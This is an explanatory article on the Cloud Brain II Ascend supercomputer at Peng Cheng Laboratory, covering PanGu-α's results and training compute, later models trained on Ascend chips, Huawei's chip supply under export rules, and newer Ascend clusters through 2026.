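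PanGu-α's lead over CPM was largest on tasks where the model had to write an answer. In the few-shot test on WebQA, a set of factual questions, PanGu-α matched the reference answer exactly 24 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for CPM. CPM was better at sorting news headlines by topic, with 70 per cent right against 64. Some of PanGu-α's wins mean little, such as its 52 per cent against CPM's 50.5 on a yes-or-no task about the keywords of scientific papers, where guessing would do about as well. Zeng and colleagues attributed the difference between the models mainly to PanGu-α's more varied training text, so the comparison reflects the quality of the corpus more than the chips.

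The 13-billion-parameter model beat the 2.6-billion one by about three points on average, though it was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The only results for the largest model, with 200 billion parameters, are its perplexity, its loss and samples of its writing. The team judged roughly 90 per cent of the samples of poetry, summaries, dialogue and fiction acceptable. Longer answers were weaker. For example, when asked how to train a cat, the model recommended finding it a good owner. Peng Cheng Laboratory said that the 200-billion model was slow and laborious to run, needing 64 chips while the smaller ones needed eight, and that its evaluation was still under way.

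The missing scores led to at least one misleading comparison. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper from the Chinese server maker Inspur, compares its 245-billion-parameter model with "PanGu-α" on two question-answering tasks and reports a large lead, but it uses the scores of the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α tested without examples. The paper also compares loss with the 200-billion-parameter model, but the difference (1.64 against 2.49) is hard to interpret because the two models were trained on different text.

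### How much computing the run took

The usual estimate for training a model of this type is six operations per weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. *ÜberWeb* (2026) also uses this estimate. The number of tokens is uncertain.

The training settings list the number 2,048 for the first 130,000 steps and 1,024 for the remaining 130,000. Each sequence of text had 1,024 tokens. If 2,048 and 1,024 are batch sizes, meaning sequences per step, then:

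130,000 × 2,048 × 1,024 + 130,000 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

6 × 207 billion × 409 billion ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations

At the theoretical peak of 256 teraFLOPS per chip, this would take 15 days, allowing for the smaller number of chips in the second half. It would also take more computing than training GPT-3, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts at 3.14 × 10²³ operations for 300 billion tokens.

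Other evidence points to about a tenth of that. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, say the team stopped after 40 billion tokens. Inspur's researchers give a computing total for PanGu-α that implies about 43 billion tokens by their own formula. Both sources probably took the number from the team's plot of loss against tokens.

The numbers in the settings are most likely chip counts, since they also exactly match the numbers of chips used in the two halves of the run. Zeng and colleagues say that the largest model's batch size was not comparable with those of the smaller models. But the 13-billion-parameter model has 1,024 in the same place, so if these numbers were batch sizes, the two models would have had the same batch size for half the run.

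The team also lists how many times training went through each source. Multiplying those passes by the size of each source gives about 318 billion tokens, which conflicts with the other evidence. But the passes would also make public datasets 30 per cent of the total, while the same list puts them at 10 per cent of the training mix. The listed passes may describe a plan for a longer run.

| Basis of the estimate | Tokens (billion) | Operations | Days at peak speed |
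|---|---|---|---|
| Settings read as batch sizes | 409 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| Passes through each source | 318 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12 |
| Inspur's computing total | 43 | 5.3 × 10²² | 1.6 |
| Ding and Xiao | 40 | 5.0 × 10²² | 1.5 |

The best estimate is 40 billion training tokens. PanGu-α would then have had about a sixth of GPT-3's computing and less than a seventh of its tokens, despite being the larger model, which fits the team's description of it as under-trained. Ding and Xiao's table gives a slightly higher total of 5.83 × 10²² operations, and their text gives 796 petaFLOPS-days, or 6.9 × 10²². The second figure matches Inspur's, which is based on eight operations per weight per token to include rematerialization.

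Zeng and colleagues did not publish how long the run took or its utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that it achieved. It lasted a few months at most, because the corpus includes web pages from December 2020 and the announcement came the following April. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 per cent utilisation for a much later model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that utilisation, training PanGu-α on 40 billion tokens would have taken about five days.

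The 2021 run was probably less efficient. Forty billion tokens over 260,000 steps is about 150 sequences per step, or roughly 9 to 13 for each copy of the model. If the pipeline had to process at least one whole sequence at a time, the chips were idle more than half the time, not counting time lost to communication. Inspur reported 45 per cent utilisation for its own model on 2,128 GPUs, and PanGu-α could hardly have reached that with such small batches.

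Ding and Xiao cite PanGu-α as a model whose performance suffered from limited computing power. The number of chips does not obviously explain this, since 2,048 Ascends at 30 per cent utilisation could have processed GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in about four weeks. Low efficiency may have made a run of that length impractical, and the move to 1,024 chips shows that the machine was also in demand for other projects.

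### What the team released

By April 2021 the code for MindSpore's parallel training was public. The team had not yet decided whether to release the models or offer access through an online service, and was still considering whether it could legally publish any of the training text.

Gao's slides, from June 2021 or later, describe the code, model and corpus as fully open, and list both the 13-billion and 200-billion-parameter models. The project page only partly supports this. It provides code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Peng Cheng Laboratory also lets registered users download weights for the 2.6-billion and 13-billion models. The page lists the 200-billion model with a size in the terabyte range but no download link.

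The page links to material on collecting and processing text for the corpus. MindFormers' *PanguAlpha*, a guide to running the model in MindSpore, uses a different collection, WuDao, as its example training data. Outside researchers could study and adapt the smaller models, but they could not run the 200-billion-parameter model to obtain its missing test scores.

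## Later models, chip supply and larger Ascend clusters, 2021 to 2026

The laboratory and Huawei built PanGu-α with Huawei's own software. The best-documented model that followed it was ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Chinese language model with 260 billion weights from the Chinese search company Baidu, which used its own framework. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, describe training it on Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory and on NVIDIA V100s at Baidu. They don't name Cloud Brain II, but it was almost certainly the machine used at the laboratory, since the work there ran on up to 1,920 Ascend 910s.

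### Models after PanGu-α

Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, needed a new connection to Huawei's software, which Huawei was still changing quickly. The chips performed well in half precision but were slow at small calculations and at calculations of varying size, both of which are common in language models. The team converted the varying sizes to fixed ones.

The small calculations also unbalanced the pipeline. ERNIE 3.0 Titan has 48 very large layers, followed by much smaller ones for either understanding or writing text. An Ascend chip takes relatively long to start each small operation, so a division of work that suited GPUs left most of the chips waiting for the last few. The team moved from 1,568 chips to 1,920 and divided the layers differently. Throughput rose to 2.17 times its previous level with 22 per cent more chips, so each chip did almost 80 per cent more work.

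The chip counts suggest what changed. Each setup trained four copies of the model, so one copy went from 392 chips to 480:

392 = 8 × 49 and 480 = 8 × 60

If eight chips shared each pipeline stage, each of the 48 large layers could have had its own stage in both setups. The 12 small layers would have shared one stage in the first setup and each had their own in the second. A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage, so splitting an overloaded stage could explain the gain.

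*End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports 91.7 per cent weak scaling efficiency for the improved setup. Going from one copy of the model to four, with four times the data per step, gave about 3.7 times the throughput. That is a good result for the network, but it doesn't show how fast each chip was, because slow code can scale well too. The paper gives no utilisation figure for the Ascends. For V100s, it reports 48.65 per cent of peak on a 146-billion-weight model with 512 chips.

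Making every layer wider would have left one table of weights too big for the memory of a server with eight 32-gigabyte chips, so the team widened only part of each layer. While training was still under way, Sun and colleagues reported better results than earlier models on 68 datasets. They did not say how much of the training took place on each company's chips.

CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-weight model that writes computer code, may also have been trained on Cloud Brain II. *CodeGeeX* (2023) describes two months of training on 1,536 Ascend 910s with MindSpore. Few clusters had that many of the chips, but that isn't enough to identify the machine. Each copy of the model occupied eight chips and used about 27 of the 32 gigabytes of memory on each. The developers sped up training by merging several small operations into one, which reduces the start-up delay that had also slowed ERNIE.

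The laboratory also had its own family of PengCheng models. Gao's slides list five: PanGu, Dasheng for vision, Changxi for mixed media, Tongyan for translation and Tongtu for graph networks. Only PanGu's training is fully documented. The Dasheng diagram shows Cloud Brain II training a large vision model, from which engineers would make smaller ones for traffic and policing, and lists versions with up to about 5 billion weights. Tongyan extends a light version of PanGu-α to translate between many languages, but its slide gives no size. There are no chip counts for the other four models, so they add little to the evidence on large-scale training.

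In an earlier translation experiment, the laboratory trained the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α on 300 gigabytes of Chinese text and 10 gigabytes each of Urdu, Arabic, Thai and Hindi. The model scored 20.4 translating Chinese into Arabic, compared with 14.6 for Baidu's translator, and 43.7 translating Arabic into Chinese, compared with Baidu's 34.3. The scores are probably BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

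### A 2025 model and the limits of half precision

*PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent and smallest model with a likely link to the machine. Tsinghua University and the laboratory developed the 2-billion-weight model, which was trained on "Ascend 910A clusters". The 910A is a later name for the original Ascend 910. The report doesn't name the machine or give a chip count, but Cloud Brain II is the most likely candidate.

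Kaiyuan-2B is small but it read 2.2 trillion tokens, about 55 times as many as the best estimate for PanGu-α. By the usual formula:

6 × 2.03 billion × 2.2 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²² operations

That is about half the computing of PanGu-α, for a model with a hundredth of the weights.

The long run exposed a weakness in the 910A chip, which offers only half precision for fast matrix arithmetic. The largest number this format can hold is 65,504. In a test with a 3-billion-weight model, some values passing between layers grew past 10,000 after a trillion tokens. Training software normally multiplies the error signals by a large factor so that tiny ones don't round to zero. As the values approached the limit, the software cut that factor to avoid overflow, and many small signals rounded to zero. Training then became inaccurate and sometimes failed.

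To train Kaiyuan-2B on the chip in 2025, the team had to change the model to work around the chip's arithmetic. They rescaled the output of each block before adding it to the running total, and passed the final scores through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30. The model then finished training and did better than other fully open models of its size, but worse than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Luo and colleagues attributed the gap to Qwen's far larger training data.

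### A shared machine

The laboratory also used Cloud Brain II to build a community around Huawei's software. From March 2021, volunteers and students in a programme called OpenI Assembly converted existing models to MindSpore. They tuned each model for speed and accuracy, and it had to pass an acceptance test before publication. Gao counts more than 70 models after three rounds, over 60 per cent of the converted models in MindSpore's public collection. This share suggests that few people outside the programme were converting models on their own.

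Competitions brought in more users. One software contest offered over 5,000 entrants 35 tasks and more than 80 petaFLOPS of the machine's capacity, about 8 per cent of the total, or roughly 310 chips. Gao also wanted cities to store government data there. Outsiders would write programs using sample data and submit them to run on the full set, and staff would check the results before releasing them. He acknowledged in his slides that a program could hide private data in its results.

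Cloud Brain II is most widely used through the China Computing Net, the laboratory's project to link computing centres. By November 2025 the network connected nodes in more than 20 cities and served tens of thousands of researchers with support from Cloud Brain II, according to Gu's People's Daily article *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025). Gu doesn't break down the work by machine, so Cloud Brain II's share of those users is unknown.

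### Who made the chips

Gao accurately calls the Ascend 910 "self-designed", but the chip was not fully domestic, because TSMC made it in Taiwan on what was then one of the world's most advanced production processes. US export rules forced Huawei to stop production there in 2020, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

The US blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, but TSMC could still make the company's chips. In May 2020 the US extended its rules to foreign factories that used American technology, though TSMC could finish chips already in production and ship them until mid-September. Cloud Brain II moved into its building on 15 September, around the time of that deadline, and began trial operation in October.

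The machine needed very few wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. CSET calculates that about 120 of the Ascend 910's main processor dies fit on a wafer:

4,096 chips ÷ 120 chips per wafer ≈ 34 wafers

Even if half the chips had been faulty, 70 wafers would have been enough. Huawei could easily have had these before the deadline, so the cut-off came too late to stop Cloud Brain II. But it meant that anyone building more machines like it would have to rely on Huawei's stockpile or wait for a new chip.

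### The 910B and 910C

The new chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET believes that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes it. SMIC may not make every 910B, since in 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one.

Huawei rates the fastest 910B at 400 teraFLOPS in half precision, against 320 for the fastest version of the original 910. CSET attributes half of the 80-teraFLOPS gain to a higher clock speed and a quarter to an extra vector unit in each core, which handles work other than matrix multiplication. The last quarter is not a real improvement, because Huawei included the vector units in the 910B's rating but left them out of the 910's.

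The Ascend 910B has 20 to 25 active cores, while the original 910 has 30 to 32. According to CSET, SMIC may produce so many faulty cores that Huawei has to switch some off, or Huawei may have chosen a design with fewer cores to get more chips from each wafer. Either explanation would suggest that SMIC struggled to make enough chips.

The improvement over Cloud Brain II's chips is modest on a like-for-like count. Xue and colleagues, at the laboratory, list 256 teraFLOPS for the 910A and 294.9 for their 910B, a gain of 15 per cent. The second figure leaves out the vector units:

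20 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle × 1.8 billion cycles per second ≈ 294.9 teraFLOPS

The same chip comes to 313 under Huawei's newer way of counting. Its memory improved much more, from 32 gigabytes to 64, so a large model can fit on fewer chips.

Huawei's next chip, the 910C, puts two processor dies in one package. Later documents listed 24 cores instead of 50, probably because they counted only one die. CSET thought Huawei had cut the chip's specification back to the 910B's level, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two dies with 24 matrix cores each. Xue and colleagues list 378.9 teraFLOPS per die for a 25-core version, or about 758 for the whole chip, nearly three times the speed of a Cloud Brain II chip. The 910C also supports BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a far wider range of numbers than half precision and largely avoids the overflow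 problems that Kaiyuan-2B had.

### Cloud Brain III and the larger clusters

The laboratory's successor machine, Cloud Brain III, was running by June 2026, when it took first place in the IO500 storage ranking. In its announcement, Huawei mentions 664 compute nodes but not their chips or total capacity.

Cloud Brain III's nodes may contain 910Cs. Xue and colleagues describe a 910C cluster whose servers each have four of the chips and two Kunpeng processors. Cloud Brain III ran 120 processes per node in the storage test, which would fit on two 64-core Kunpengs. If Cloud Brain III is the cluster they describe, its 664 nodes would have 2,656 chips and a half-precision performance of about 2 exaFLOPS, roughly double Cloud Brain II's. The test may not have used every node, so the whole machine could be larger.

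Other Ascend installations had grown much faster. Shenzhen switched on a new cluster on 26 March 2026. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* puts its capacity at 14,000 petaFLOPS, including 3,000 from an earlier phase. MENA Startup Digest's *Shenzhen Launches 10,000-Card Huawei AI Cluster to Challenge Global Compute Limits* identifies the chips as 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. That many 910Cs would provide only about 7,600 petaFLOPS at half precision, so either the cluster has many more chips or the total is for lower-precision arithmetic.

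At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei showed its newest system, a "supernode", which is a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one computer. It had 1,024 Ascend 950 chips and a rating of one exaFLOPS, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. This rating isn't directly comparable with Cloud Brain II's, which is the same figure from four times as many chips, because the supernode's is for 8-bit numbers, which are easier to process than the 16-bit numbers used to rate Cloud Brain II.

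The largest site in the table below is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's 910B and 910C chips match 81,000 NVIDIA H100s and draw 170 megawatts. At CSET's figure of 989.5 teraFLOPS per H100, that would be about 80 exaFLOPS, or more than 70 times Cloud Brain II's capacity. But a data centre can serve many customers at once, and the estimate doesn't show that all the chips can work on one model.

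| System | Date | Chips | Half-precision capacity (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | October 2020 | 4,096 Ascend 910 | 1.05 |
| Shenzhen cluster | March 2026 | about 10,000, reportedly Ascend 910C | 14 announced, precision unclear |
| Cloud Brain III | June 2026 | unknown; about 2,700 if the tested nodes use 910Cs | unknown; about 2 on the same assumption |
| Ascend 950 supernode | July 2026 | 1,024 Ascend 950 | none given; 1 in 8-bit arithmetic |
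| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | at least 100,000 Ascend 910B and 910C (estimate) | about 80 (estimate) |

### Training on the newer chips

The best recent evidence that Ascend clusters can train large models is Huawei's own 6,000-chip training run, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE*. The run reached 30 per cent utilisation, which is workable but well below the 48.65 per cent that Baidu reached on V100s. The comparison is loose because Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights and so has to move more data between chips.

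Xue and colleagues reached 324 teraFLOPS in half-precision matrix multiplication on a 910C die, 85.5 per cent of its peak. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers, which is limited by memory speed, reached only 0.7 to 1.5 teraFLOPS on the 910B and 910C, and the newer 910C was only slightly faster. Much of the loss in a full training run therefore probably comes from moving data and from the smaller steps between the big multiplications, rather than from the matrix units.

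Users also complain about software. Most AI tools are written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, says that adapting CUDA-based training frameworks to Ascend takes a lot of work and loses speed. Its developers built a separate framework. The paper also criticises the chips' memory and the slow links between chips. The complaint about links doesn't apply to the laboratory's 910C servers, which use a faster Huawei connection.

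Running trained models raises similar difficulties. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The developers of the Ascend version have to rewrite large parts of the original, and the features that work vary from one release to the next. Baidu's engineers had faced a similar problem with changing software in 2021.

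### Whether Cloud Brain II still runs

Cloud Brain II was in service in November 2025, when Gu described it as supporting the China Computing Net. By then it was a small part of the country's AI computing capacity, which Gu puts at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025. That is about 750 times the machine's peak if both figures are in half precision.

Cloud Brain II was probably still running in 2026. The July 2026 study by Xue and colleagues includes tests on a cluster at the laboratory with at least 128 910A chips. Each server had four Kunpeng processors alongside its 910A chips, the same unusual mix as in Cloud Brain II. The cluster ran version 6.3 of Huawei's software, while the laboratory's 910B and 910C systems had moved to version 8.0.
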